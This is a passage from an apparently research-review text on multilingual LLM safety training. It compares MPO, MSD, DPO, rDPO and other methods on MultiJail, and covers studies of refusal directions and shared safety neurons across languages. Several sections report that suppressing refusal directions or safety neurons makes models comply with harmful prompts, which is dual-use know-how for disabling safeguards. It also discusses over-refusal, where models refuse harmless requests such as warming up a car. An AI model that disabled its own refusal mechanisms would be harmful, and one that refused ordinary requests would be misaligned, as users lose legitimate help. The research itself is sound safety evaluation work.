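The paper concludes that safety is fairly insensitive to moderate translation noise, but over-refusal could also explain the result. Every prompt in the training set came with a refusal or another safe answer as the preferred one, so the model could learn to refuse almost any Bengali or Pashto text. It could learn this from garbled prompts just as well as from good ones, and the share of safe answers would stay high. The falling MMMLU-lite scores show that poor translations do some harm, but multiple-choice questions don't measure over-refusal. Harmless Bengali requests,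 including one about warming up a car, would test for it directly.

The same caution applies to LASA, whose average ASR on MultiJail stayed around 1.7% whether GPT-4o, Google Translate or NLLB supplied the translations. A few errors should hardly affect the search for the middle layer, which averages over many prompts. But if a Korean training prompt loses its harmful meaning in translation but keeps its "malicious" label, the classifier learns to flag a harmless question, and ASR can't reveal that. This error can't occur in Swahili, because LASA has no labelled training prompts in that language.

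In MSD, the teacher receives the harmless Bengali question alongside the harmful English one. It will probably refuse, and the student then learns to refuse a question about warming up a car. Each prompt has its own loss, so correct translations in other languages don't counteract the error as they do in MLC. Mistranslating a harmful question as a harmless one would be more dangerous. The Swahili word "dawa" can mean medicine or a drug. If a developer translated a Swahili question about illegal drugs into an English one about medicine, the teacher might answer helpfully, and the student would learn to comply with the original request.

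Qin and colleagues acknowledge the risk but didn't train on deliberately worse translations. Their instruction-only version suggests a way to avoid relying on a translator, since its teacher works from the target-language prompt alone. For Qwen3, this version came within two points of the full method on MultiJail. However, the model then has to understand the prompt by itself, and Qwen3 misread a Swahili question about selling sex as one about a wedding.

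## Safety mechanisms shared across languages inside the model

LASA made Qwen2.5 much safer in Swahili without any Swahili answers or safety labels. Such an effect must depend on parts of the model that Swahili shares with the training languages. Several teams have looked for these parts. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways languages could share them. English might be a hub, so that only its safety mechanism carries over to other languages. Or all languages might use much the same mechanism, in which case transfer from German or Thai would work as well as transfer from English.

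### Activations, neurons and directions

A model processes each token in a series of layers. The activation at a layer is the list of numbers, usually several thousand, that represents the token there. A neuron is one unit of a layer, such as a single row of a weight matrix. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in the activation, and shifting the activation along some directions can make a refusal more or less likely.

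To find a refusal direction, researchers subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

$$r = \bar v_{\text{harmful}} - \bar v_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here is an invented example with activations of only two numbers:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Average for harmful prompts | (5, 3) | (3, 6) |
| Average for harmless prompts | (1, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Difference | (4, 2) | (2, 1) |

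The difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts points in the same direction in both languages, but it is half as long in Swahili. The model therefore separates the two kinds of prompts less clearly in Swahili.

### One direction for refusal

Wang and colleagues translated English prompts into 13 other languages and tested models from four families on 572 harmful prompts per language. Suppressing the English refusal direction made the models comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages too. Suppressing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect in the three models tested, raising compliance to near or above 90% in the languages where the model normally refuses. Strengthening a direction reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages.

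This is causal evidence that one direction influences refusal in many languages. But the model recognises harm before it refuses, and the team dropped harmful prompts that the model showed no tendency to refuse before computing each direction. A shared direction therefore describes refusals that do happen, and the model may still not refuse a harmful Swahili prompt.

Wang and colleagues attribute unsafe answers outside English to harmful and harmless prompts lying closer together in other languages, even though the directions are roughly parallel across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Silhouette score for this separation was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in four other languages. The evidence is correlational, and Yoruba fits the explanation poorly. It had the highest score of the four, yet Llama complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, which had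 the lowest score.

An intervention gives the explanation stronger support. The team took prompts the model had failed to refuse and shifted their activations towards those of prompts it had refused. The model then refused nearly all of them.

### Languages where the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on Qwen2.5 14B with machine-translated prompts in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts, in per cent:

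| Direction suppressed | English prompts | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Ivanova's conclusion that universality is a matter of degree fits her table better than her conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. The Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian, a large effect, although the English direction had a larger one.

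The directions may also be weak partly because of how she obtained them. When a model refuses only about one harmful request in ten, there are few refusals from which to compute a direction. The Bashkir signal also resembled the English one most closely in layers later than the one she used. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and trusts the Bashkir ones least.

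Strengthening the English refusal direction lowered compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova treats the Bashkir and Tajik results as a sign of limited transfer, though compliance fell by about half in both languages, where the model had rarely refused before. Qwen can evidently refuse in Bashkir, but Bashkir prompts seldom trigger a refusal on their own. These figures cover only harmful prompts, and strengthening the direction could make the model refuse harmless ones too.

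### Finding shared neurons and pathways

Many neurons contribute to a direction. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang and colleagues tried to find the individual neurons that matter for safety. They searched the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and treated each row or column of the weight matrices there as a neuron.

The researchers measured how much the model's output representation changed without each neuron, first on jailbreak prompts and then on ordinary questions. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on jailbreak prompts and removed those that were also in the top 3% for ordinary questions. This removed most of them, because 91–95% of the top neurons were the same for both. The rest are the safety neurons for the language of the prompts. The shared safety neurons are those on both the English list and another language's list, and according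 to the paper they make up less than 0.3% of all neurons.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *Who Bridges Safety?* that a list of separate neurons leaves out how the neurons work together. They used a similar subtraction to search the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They then connected safety neurons in neighbouring layers into pathways, using two kinds of link.

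The first kind joins neurons that tend to be active on the same harmful prompts. If neurons $a$ and $b$ are active on shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the prompts, and both are active on a share $p_{ab}$, the correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{p_{ab} - p_a p_b}{\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)\,p_b(1-p_b)}}$$

Suppose two neurons are each active on 40% of prompts, whether harmful or harmless. If they were independent, both would be active on 16%. If both are instead active on 30% of harmful prompts and 18% of harmless ones, $\phi$ is 0.58 for harmful prompts and 0.08 for harmless ones, so their activity is correlated mainly on harmful prompts. The minimum $\phi$ in the study is only 0.02, so some links could be very weak, although they must also pass tests for statistical significance and specificity to harmful prompts.

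To identify the second kind of link, the team intervened by setting one neuron to its usual value for harmless prompts. They then measured how strongly a neuron in the next layer reacted, compared with its reaction to the same change in random neurons. A shared pathway consists of links that English and another language have in common.

Both teams describe the components they found to be shared across languages as a bridge. One team searched only attention blocks and the other only feed-forward blocks, so the two sets of components have no neurons in common, and neither can be the only place where languages share safety mechanisms.

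### What the random controls show

Both teams suppressed the components they had found, then suppressed the same number of random ones. The table gives the resulting change in ASR on MultiJail, in percentage points. The average in the first row includes English, while the other rows cover only non-English languages.

| Components | Qwen3 8B, chosen | Qwen3 8B, random | Llama 3.1 8B, chosen | Llama 3.1 8B, random |
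|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety neurons | +32.6 | +2.7 | +36.0 | +2.8 |
| Shared safety neurons | +11.9 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +1.4 |
| All safety pathways | +33.5 | +1.2 | +17.2 | −2.8 |
| Shared safety pathways | +35.2 | +0.2 | +9.8 | −2.8 |

The random controls show that losing just any small set of neurons doesn't make a model unsafe, and that the chosen components help to produce refusals. It is less clear how much the shared components contribute. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of the shared neurons comparable to that of all safety neurons, but it was only about a third as large in Qwen3 and a sixth as large in Llama. The shared set is smaller, so each of its neurons may still matter a good deal. In Qwen3, suppressing the shared pathways did slightly more harm than suppressing all the pathways that contain them, so the effects aren't simply additive.

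Random neurons are usually unimportant, and both teams selected neurons for their importance, so a fairer control would use equally important neurons. Miao and colleagues ran such a test on Qwen3, using unlinked safety neurons of similar importance and activity. Suppressing the pathway neurons raised ASR by 61 points on AdvBench-x, another set of translated harmful prompts, and by 36 points on MultiJail. Suppressing the matched neurons raised it by 9 points on AdvBench-x and almost nothing on MultiJail. This is the best evidence that the connections matter, though it comes from a single model.

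The judging adds some uncertainty, because GPT-4o and a second automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed on 97% of sampled English answers but only 65–67% of those in Swahili, Nepali and Bengali.

Both teams also report that languages with more safety neurons or pathways had lower attack success rates before training. This is only a correlation. A language with plenty of pre-training text could have more of these components and better safety for separate reasons.

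### Training only the chosen components

Both methods train on English refusals and their translations, but update only the English safety components:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ contains a 1 for each parameter to train and a 0 for each one to freeze, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Training on a Swahili refusal produces a gradient for the whole model, but the zeros in $m$ block every change outside the English safety components, so the model has to learn the refusal with parts it already uses to refuse in English.

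Neuron training updated 0.51–0.57% of the parameters, and pathway training updated 0.46–0.71%. The first range is puzzling because the subtraction should leave only about 0.15–0.17% of the attention neurons for English. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have trained more than just the safety neurons.

Both methods lowered ASR in all three models. To see how much the choice of components contributed, each team also trained a random set of the same size. The next table shows the improvement from random components as a share of the improvement from the chosen ones, calculated from the average MultiJail results:

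| Random components | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention neurons | 62% | 4% | 63% |
| Feed-forward pathways | 16% | 6% | 85% |

Almost all of the benefit in Qwen3 depended on choosing the right components. In Llama, randomly chosen components gave most of the benefit, so the improvement there probably came mainly from the translated refusals themselves.

A derivation by Miao and colleagues helps to explain this. Let $g_E$ and $g_S$ be the gradients of the English and Swahili losses on the shared pathway, and let $\alpha$ be the weight of the Swahili data. After a small training step, the Swahili loss changes by about

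$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_S \approx -\eta\,\big(g_S \cdot g_E + \alpha\,\lVert g_S\rVert^2\big)$$

Take $g_E = (1, 0.5)$ and $g_S = (0.4, -1)$. The first term is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so training on English alone would make the Swahili loss slightly worse. With $\alpha = 1$, the Swahili data add 1.16 and the Swahili loss falls. As Miao and colleagues point out, two languages can therefore share a pathway even if training on English doesn't help the other language. They found that agreement between English and the other languages on the shared pathways was positive everywhere and higher than on random pathways.

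The second term is never negative, whichever parameters a developer trains. In the derivation, attributing the improvement to the shared pathway requires assuming that parameters outside a language's own pathway hardly affect its safety loss. The success of random pathways in Llama suggests that this assumption doesn't hold for that model.

The evidence for training pathways rather than separate neurons also comes mainly from Qwen3. Training all the safety neurons, linked or not, gave Gemma an ASR of 2.9% on MultiJail, compared with 2.3% for the pathways alone. For Qwen3, the figures were 23.7% and 8.3%. Using either kind of link alone also left Qwen3's ASR above 23%. These are large differences for a modest change in which neurons are trained, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

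If the components are shared, training them on English refusals alone should help other languages, but the results conflict. In the pathway study, English-only data lowered Gemma's attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, close to the result with translations. In the neuron study, English-only training raised Gemma's ASR from 10.9% to 23.5%.

Both teams also left one language out of the translated data and found that ASR still fell in that language. In Llama, neuron training without Bengali lowered Bengali ASR from around 70% to around 14%. This is good evidence of zero-shot transfer, but neither team repeated the test with random components, so the benefit could have reached Bengali through other shared parts of the model.

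In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) group sparse weight editing (Liang et al., 2026) with shared-neuron training, as methods that locate safety representations in the weights and transfer them between languages. Sparse weight editing would need the same controls to show that the choice of weights matters.

### When safety and language are entangled

To refuse properly in Hindi, a model has to decline and keep writing in Hindi. Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured how closely these two abilities are linked in eight languages. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the same models in which Wang and colleagues tested the German, Chinese and Thai directions.

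A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an activation into a few active features, each with its own direction. One study used this tool to pick, in each layer, the five features most closely associated with harmful answers and the five most closely associated with the language of the prompt. It measured entanglement as the cosine similarity between the directions of the two groups, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. In the late layers, where the safety signal is strongest, entanglement averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma.

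One experiment tested the effect of suppressing features associated with harmful answers in Hindi. Another tested the effect of replacing Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones while the models answered Vietnamese prompts.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi: similarity of harm and language features | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Hindi: fully fluent answers afterwards | 76% | 79% | 95% |
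| Vietnamese and Chinese: similarity of safety features | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Vietnamese: fall in harmful answers (points) | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Vietnamese: fall in lines written in Vietnamese (points) | 0.4 | 61.3 | 5.1 |

Harmful answers became less common in all three models in both experiments, and Wang and colleagues' directions also worked in all three. This suggests that languages can share safety mechanisms even in models with more entanglement. But entanglement was associated with side effects, such as poorer fluency and switching to another language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar avoided the language switch by using safety features unrelated to language identity. The model then kept writing in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 12.4% instead of 20.4%.

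Changing the features tests causation, but the link between entanglement and side effects is a correlation across three models. Gemma's autoencoders also came from a different source than the other two sets, which could affect the comparison. The paper is inconsistent about whether the features for harmful or for harmless answers are more closely tied to language, so it doesn't show whether refusal transfers less easily than the recognition of harm.

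English had the least in common with the other languages in the late layers of all three models. This seems to contradict a universal refusal direction, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones and averaged over whole activations, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared harmful and harmless answers to ethically ambiguous questions and counted only the top five features. An intervention is stronger evidence than a lack of overlap for judging whether an English direction works in other languages.

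Entanglement might also explain why some models in earlier sections became safer by replying in English, but the studies that reported this didn't measure entanglement.

### Predictions for a new language

| Account | What to measure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Universal direction | How often the model already refuses | English safety transfers well if refusals are common, and only partly if they are rare |
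| Shared neurons | How many safety neurons the language shares with English | More shared neurons mean better safety before training, and training them helps even without data in the language |
| Safety pathways | Whether English and the new language push the shared pathway the same way | English data help if they do; otherwise the model needs refusals in the new language |
| Entanglement | How similar the safety and language features are | Safety can improve either way, but high similarity makes a reply in the wrong language more likely |

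A developer can measure the refusal rate with a set of translated prompts, but the other three checks require access to the model's internals. The two accounts differ on languages like Bashkir, in which Qwen2.5 14B almost never refuses. If the neuron account is right, training the English safety neurons on refusals in other languages should help even without Bashkir examples. If the pathway account is right, the benefit depends on whether Bashkir and English gradients agree, which is doubtful for a language with so little text. To test both accounts, a developer could train one copy of the model with Bashkir refusals and one without, and compare each with a copy in which randomly chosen components are trained instead.

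## Measured results against DPO, RLHF and other baselines

Zhao and colleagues, in their study of MPO, and Qin and colleagues, in their study of MSD, each compared at least ten methods by training the same models on the same data and testing them on MultiJail. But DPO, rDPO and MPO finish in a different order in the two studies.

### The two comparisons

| | Zhao and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
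|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 100 from PKU-SafeRLHF | 2,800 from XSafety |
| Training languages | English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali |
| Source of the answer pairs | The model's own refusal and an unsafe answer from the dataset, put through Google Translate | GPT-4o, writing both answers in each language |
| Learning rates tried | 0.0000003 to 0.000001 | 0.0000005 to 0.00002 |
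| MultiJail languages tested | 6 | 10 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Irrelevant or unintelligible answers | Count as failures | Count as failures |

Zhao and colleagues' average ASR on MultiJail, in per cent, was:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.91 | 10.95 | 37.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.28 | 10.11 | 35.24 |
| DPO | 14.65 | 10.64 | 36.03 |
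| IPO | 19.10 | 11.06 | 35.72 |
| rDPO | 33.34 | 11.27 | 36.19 |
| KTO | 18.57 | 10.37 | 35.50 |
| ORPO | 11.48 | 8.78 | 36.25 |
| MPO | 5.98 | 6.77 | 30.32 |

MPO also had the lowest average failure rate on two other tests. On AdvBench-x, Llama 3.1 failed on 2.3% of prompts after MPO and 5.4% after DPO. On CSRT, where a prompt can combine up to ten languages, the figures were 1.6% and 5.7%.

On Gemma and Qwen, DPO, rDPO and KTO all ended within about two points of the untrained model. Seven hundred pairs at low learning rates may have been too little training for these methods. If so, MPO would be the better choice for a small dataset, but the results would not show that it is better in general.

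Qin and colleagues' averages cover ten languages, six of which had no training data:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.21 | 22.03 | 21.68 | 20.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.48 | 26.03 | 17.08 | 15.59 |
| DPO | 8.44 | 18.70 | 19.53 | 14.13 |
| rDPO | 6.09 | 18.48 | 19.65 | 12.92 |
| KTO | 6.98 | 17.81 | 18.70 | 12.38 |
| ORPO | 11.11 | 17.24 | 19.14 | 13.11 |
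| SDRRL | 12.61 | 11.18 | 14.16 | 16.25 |
| MPO | 11.84 | 19.68 | 12.44 | 14.86 |
| MSD, off-policy | 2.92 | 8.86 | 9.90 | 10.41 |
| MSD, on-policy | 2.03 | 2.48 | 10.04 | 5.94 |

MSD beat every baseline on all four models, while the best baseline was a different one each time: rDPO, SDRRL, MPO and KTO.

MSD kept its lead when Qin and colleagues gave supervised fine-tuning, DPO and on-policy MSD 30 minutes each on one GPU, so longer training doesn't explain it. Llama 3 reached 12.3% with supervised fine-tuning, 11.1% with DPO and 2.7% with MSD. Qwen3 reached 18.3%, 20.5% and 11.0%, respectively.

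A stronger teacher didn't help either. When the much larger Qwen3-32B taught Qwen3 8B by scoring the student's own answers, ASR was 12.1%, compared with 10.0% for MSD.

The two methods that don't change the model's parameters did poorly. PolyRefuse, which strengthens the refusal direction that Wang and colleagues described, slightly raised ASR in three of the four models. This is puzzling because Wang and colleagues brought compliance close to zero in most languages by strengthening a direction. Self-Defense, which prompts the model to check its own answer, cut Llama 3's ASR in Swahili from 69.5% to 14.3%, but raised it from 2.5% to 14.6% in English and from 10.8% to 42.5% in Thai.

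### Why MPO and DPO change places

DPO did better than MPO on Llama 3, the reverse of the order on Llama 3.1. Much of this comes from the choice of test languages. The next table recalculates Qin and colleagues' averages for the six languages that Zhao and colleagues used:

| Training | Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Qin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Qin and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B |
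|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 21.0 | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 14.7 | 11.4 | 36.0 | 21.0 |
| rDPO | 33.3 | 7.1 | 36.2 | 19.9 |
| KTO | 18.6 | 9.6 | 35.5 | 19.0 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 11.2 | 30.3 | 15.7 |
| MSD, on-policy | – | 1.7 | – | 8.0 |

On these languages, MPO performs about as well as DPO on Llama 3 and much better on Qwen2.5. DPO performs slightly better only on Llama 2.

The other four languages are Italian, Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese. On Qwen2.5, MPO roughly doubled the ASR in Thai, from 6.7% to 13.3%, and in Javanese, from 15.6% to 31.4%. In Swahili, MPO lowered ASR from 99.1% to 56.5%, while DPO lowered it only to 97.5%. None of these three languages was in the training data, and the mixed results suggest that MPO may transfer unreliably to new languages.

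The results also depend on the choice of test prompts. Qin and colleagues' second test uses 500 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts translated by GPT-4o. On that test, MPO beat DPO on three of the four models, including Llama 3, where the attack success rate was 4.4% after MPO and 8.6% after DPO.

Even on the shared languages, MPO's advantage is much smaller on Llama 3 than on Llama 3.1. The cause may be data quality, since the answers in Qin and colleagues' pairs didn't match across languages. Or it may be the model itself, since Llama 3 still failed more often in Bengali after MPO (22.2%) than before training (14.0%), while Qwen3 did not.

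The figures also need checking. MPO's results for Llama 3 on MultiJail are 14.92% in Thai and 22.22% in Bengali, and the same two numbers appear for Swahili and Javanese. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

### The conflict over rDPO

rDPO was the best baseline on Llama 3, but it left Llama 3.1 slightly less safe than no training at all. The test languages don't explain this conflict, which is limited to these two models. In the other five comparisons, rDPO and DPO scored within 1.3 points of each other.

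Swahili accounts for both extremes. When it is excluded, rDPO lowers Llama 3.1's average ASR from 30.7% to 28.6%, so it is no longer worse than no training, although DPO lowers the average to 10.2%. On Llama 3, rDPO and DPO tie at 3.5% without Swahili, so rDPO's lead there comes entirely from Swahili, where its ASR is 29.5% and DPO's is 53.3%.

That still leaves a large difference between the two Llama models. Nobody has tested the reasons, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

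rDPO assumes that a set fraction of preference labels are flipped. Both teams paired a refusal or other safe reply with an unsafe one, so rDPO had few flipped labels to correct. Zhao and colleagues list assumed flip rates of up to 0.5 among the settings they searched, and at 0.5 the rDPO loss divides by zero. A rate of 0.4 would add a constant 2 to the weight on each pair's gradient, four times the full weight DPO applies at the start of training. Training would then keep widening the gap in likelihood between the two answers long after the model had learned the preference.

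But pushing that hard should damage the model's general ability, and Llama 3.1 scored slightly higher on MT-Bench after rDPO (5.38) than before (5.17). This explanation looks weak unless the chosen rate was high and the training very short.

Poor translation is another possible cause of rDPO's higher ASR. Google Translate's Swahili is probably worse than its Chinese, and rDPO's ASR rose most in Swahili, from 37.8% to 56.8%. But DPO trained on the same Swahili text, and its ASR stayed at 37.1%. Poor translation therefore can't fully explain the rise unless rDPO is more sensitive to it than DPO is, for example because rDPO pushes the model harder on every pair.

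The teams also used very different amounts of data. Qin and colleagues had 2,800 prompts in each of four languages, enough for up to 11,200 pairs, or 16 times as many as Zhao and colleagues had. They also tried learning rates up to 20 times higher. A method that needs a lot of training to take effect would do well only in Qin and colleagues' study. The choice of model is a less likely cause because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related, but no experiment rules it out.

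The tables may contain a mistake. Zhao and colleagues also tested R-DPO, a different method that penalises long answers, and the two similar names may have been mixed up. For Llama 3.1, their paper gives rDPO and R-DPO identical mathematics scores in each of the four languages and the same ASR on CSRT, 11.43%. If the MultiJail results were also swapped, rDPO's average would be 26.5%, which is better than no training.

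Neither paper reports how much its results vary across repeated training runs. Rerunning rDPO on Llama 3.1 several times, with assumed flip rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, would answer most of these questions with little compute.

### The cost in general ability

A low ASR is worth less if the model can no longer do anything else. Both teams tested knowledge with translated multiple-choice questions, Zhao and colleagues in seven languages and Qin and colleagues in 15. The figures are the percentage of correct answers:

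| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | Llama 3 8B, knowledge | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.54 | 48.17 | 56.04 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.90 | 17.65 | 20.84 |
| DPO | 47.73 | 41.53 | 53.13 |
| rDPO | 48.07 | 22.86 | 51.89 |
| KTO | 48.19 | 33.79 | 52.36 |
| ORPO | 48.00 | 34.88 | 47.02 |
| MPO | 47.87 | 47.87 | 54.25 |
| MSD, on-policy | – | 48.16 | 58.11 |

In the first study, no method lowered Llama 3.1's knowledge score by as much as one point, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the baselines' KL constraint. In the second study, rDPO more than halved Llama 3's knowledge score despite the same constraint. Higher learning rates and more data could plausibly explain the drop, although Llama 3 is also unusually easy to degrade. On Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, DPO and rDPO changed the knowledge score by less than one point, while supervised fine-tuning lowered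 it by five to eight points.

Most of the damage was outside English. After DPO, Llama 3's knowledge score fell by only 0.9 points in English, but from 36.4% to 17.4% in Swahili. After rDPO, the score was 3.2% in Swahili and 1.3% in Yoruba. Scores that far below chance mean the model usually failed to give a valid answer. Its score on Swahili mathematics problems was 30.4% both before and after rDPO, so it could still understand Swahili.

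rDPO's success on Llama 3 is less attractive because its whole lead over DPO comes from Swahili, the language in which the model almost stopped answering multiple-choice questions. The model may have learned to refuse or deflect all Swahili prompts, which would lower both ASR and the knowledge score. The published results can't confirm this, but a developer choosing among the baselines for Llama 3 would have good reason to prefer MPO, which kept nearly all of the model's knowledge.

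### What counts as a failure

Absolute figures from the two studies aren't comparable, even for the same model. Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B without any safety training. Zhao and colleagues measured an ASR of 73.0% in Bengali and 12.7% in English on MultiJail, while Qin and colleagues measured 34.9% and 7.3%. Both teams followed the same scoring protocol and used GPT-4o. Different sampling settings, system prompts or versions of GPT-4o could account for the gap, which is larger than most differences between methods. MSD's 2.0% and MPO's 6.0% therefore shouldn't go into one ranking.

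Counting invalid (nonsensical) answers as failures also mixes them with unsafe ones. Invalid answers dominate Qwen3's Swahili results after off-policy MSD and add 5.7 points to its ten-language average of 9.9%. Similarly, after on-policy MSD, 27.6% of Qwen2.5's Swahili answers were invalid and 5.7% were unsafe.

A stricter comparison in Swahili would need the same split for the baselines, but Qin and colleagues report it only for MSD. Qwen3's ASR in Swahili was 94.9% after DPO, but the one DPO answer printed in the paper repeats a few Swahili words in a loop. If most of DPO's failures were like that, MSD's advantage in Swahili would mainly be that it produces readable refusals more often.

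Leaving Swahili out doesn't change how the methods rank on Qwen3. The average over the other nine languages is 13.5% without training, 11.1% after DPO, 5.8% after MPO and 3.6% after on-policy MSD. On Llama 3, where Qin and colleagues report few invalid answers, leaving Swahili out reduces MSD's lead over DPO from 6.4 points to 1.7.

Research on shared components uses other definitions of ASR, which causes problems when researchers borrow figures. Miao and colleagues report an average ASR of 2.3% on MultiJail for Gemma after pathway training, compared with 7.4% for MPO and 11.5% for DPO. They almost certainly took the baseline figures from Zhao and colleagues' paper rather than retraining the models. All 110 per-language figures for untrained Gemma and its ten baselines on the two benchmarks match that paper's to the second decimal place.

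The two papers report the same figures except for the averages, which differ because Miao and colleagues leave out Arabic and Japanese. Both papers even make the same rounding error, giving Gemma's English ASR after DPO as 2.23% when seven failures in 315 prompts is 2.22%.

The reused baseline results come from a different set-up than the pathway training results. Pathway training used translated refusals to 802 prompts, whereas the baselines had 100 pairs per language. Miao and colleagues also take their definition of ASR from a different paper than Zhao and colleagues do. If their judge treats meaningless replies as harmless, such replies count in favour of pathway training but against MPO. Their comparison with shared-neuron training avoids at least the difference in training data, since both methods learn from translated refusals, but the shared-neuron study's definition of ASR also differs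 from Zhao and colleagues' definition.

### How reliable the judges are

Qin and colleagues had two more models judge the answers to their PKU-SafeRLHF prompts: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The table gives average ASR in per cent:

| Training | Llama 3, GPT-4o | Llama 3, GPT-5.5 | Llama 3, GLM-5.2 | Qwen3, GPT-4o | Qwen3, GPT-5.5 | Qwen3, GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
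| None | 15.82 | 12.17 | 15.33 | 22.08 | 17.15 | 19.62 |
| DPO | 8.62 | 5.37 | 8.90 | 18.90 | 14.85 | 15.20 |
| rDPO | 6.44 | 1.41 | 3.70 | 18.70 | 14.24 | 14.61 |
| SDRRL | 7.70 | 3.10 | 6.10 | 9.12 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| MPO | 4.38 | 2.38 | 4.65 | 9.08 | 5.28 | 5.91 |
| MSD, off-policy | 1.22 | 1.15 | 3.00 | 6.54 | 4.81 | 3.90 |
| MSD, on-policy | 1.78 | 1.67 | 2.20 | 7.62 | 4.21 | 4.50 |

According to all three judges, MSD makes both models much safer and MPO beats DPO. The closer comparisons vary by judge. On Llama 3, rDPO ranks behind MPO under GPT-4o but ahead of it under both newer judges, and under GPT-5.5 it ranks between the two versions of MSD. On Qwen3, the better version of MSD leads SDRRL by 2.6 points under GPT-4o but by only 0.4 under GPT-5.5, or about 20 answers in 5,000. The paper's main text describes the rankings as consistent across judges, but its appendix more accurately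 says that they aren't identical.

Across 280,000 individual answers from all models and methods, the judges were unanimous on 85% and split on 13%. That split rate is high relative to the failure rate, since GPT-4o classed only about 14% of the answers as failures.

Five annotators read 1,956 answers, all from MSD, and their majority verdict agreed with GPT-4o's more than 97% of the time. They read no answers from DPO, rDPO or MPO, so no human checked GPT-4o's verdicts on those methods. The annotators worked from Google's English translations and could have missed problems in the original Swahili or Javanese. Zhao and colleagues also relied on English translations, which GPT-4o produced before classifying each answer.

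The largest gap in both comparisons is over-refusal, since neither paper reports how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Qin and colleagues mention using harmless requests to check whether the teacher refuses too much, but give no results. A model that declines to explain how to kill a computer process could still do very well on MultiJail and keep its knowledge and mathematics scores.

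### Where RLHF was left out

Zhao and colleagues say that RLHF and DPO both struggle with noisy multilingual data. But neither they nor Qin and colleagues test a baseline that fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. All the preference baselines in both studies train the language model directly on the preference data. Neither study therefore provides direct evidence that MPO or MSD improves on RLHF.

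Other evidence is indirect. In *The Language Barrier*, RLHF and supervised fine-tuning both did little for low-resource languages, which suggests that the model's limited ability in those languages, or the translations, was a bigger obstacle than the training method. That work predates MPO and MSD and does not show how RLHF would compare with them.

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, training Aya 23 8B, which covers 23 languages, with each method. Reinforcement learning won more comparisons of general answer quality. The paper didn't measure refusals of harmful requests, so its results show that multilingual RLHF can work well, but not that it makes a model safer.

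Neither the MPO nor the MSD comparison controls the flip rate, so the results can't show which method handles wrong labels best, even though rDPO was designed to handle them.

Researchers could fill both gaps by also running the label-swapping test, suggested earlier for MPO, on DPO, rDPO and RLHF. Zhao and colleagues' 100 pairs per language are probably too few to train a useful reward model, so a fair test of RLHF would need a dataset closer in size to Qin and colleagues'.

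## Whether English safety behaviour should be the standard

Most of the methods compared so far treat a model's English behaviour as the pattern for its other languages. The argument for doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model behaves safely in English.
2. The same behaviour counts as safe in every language.
3. The model understands the target language well enough to apply its English rules there.
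4. So the model should copy its English behaviour in the target language.

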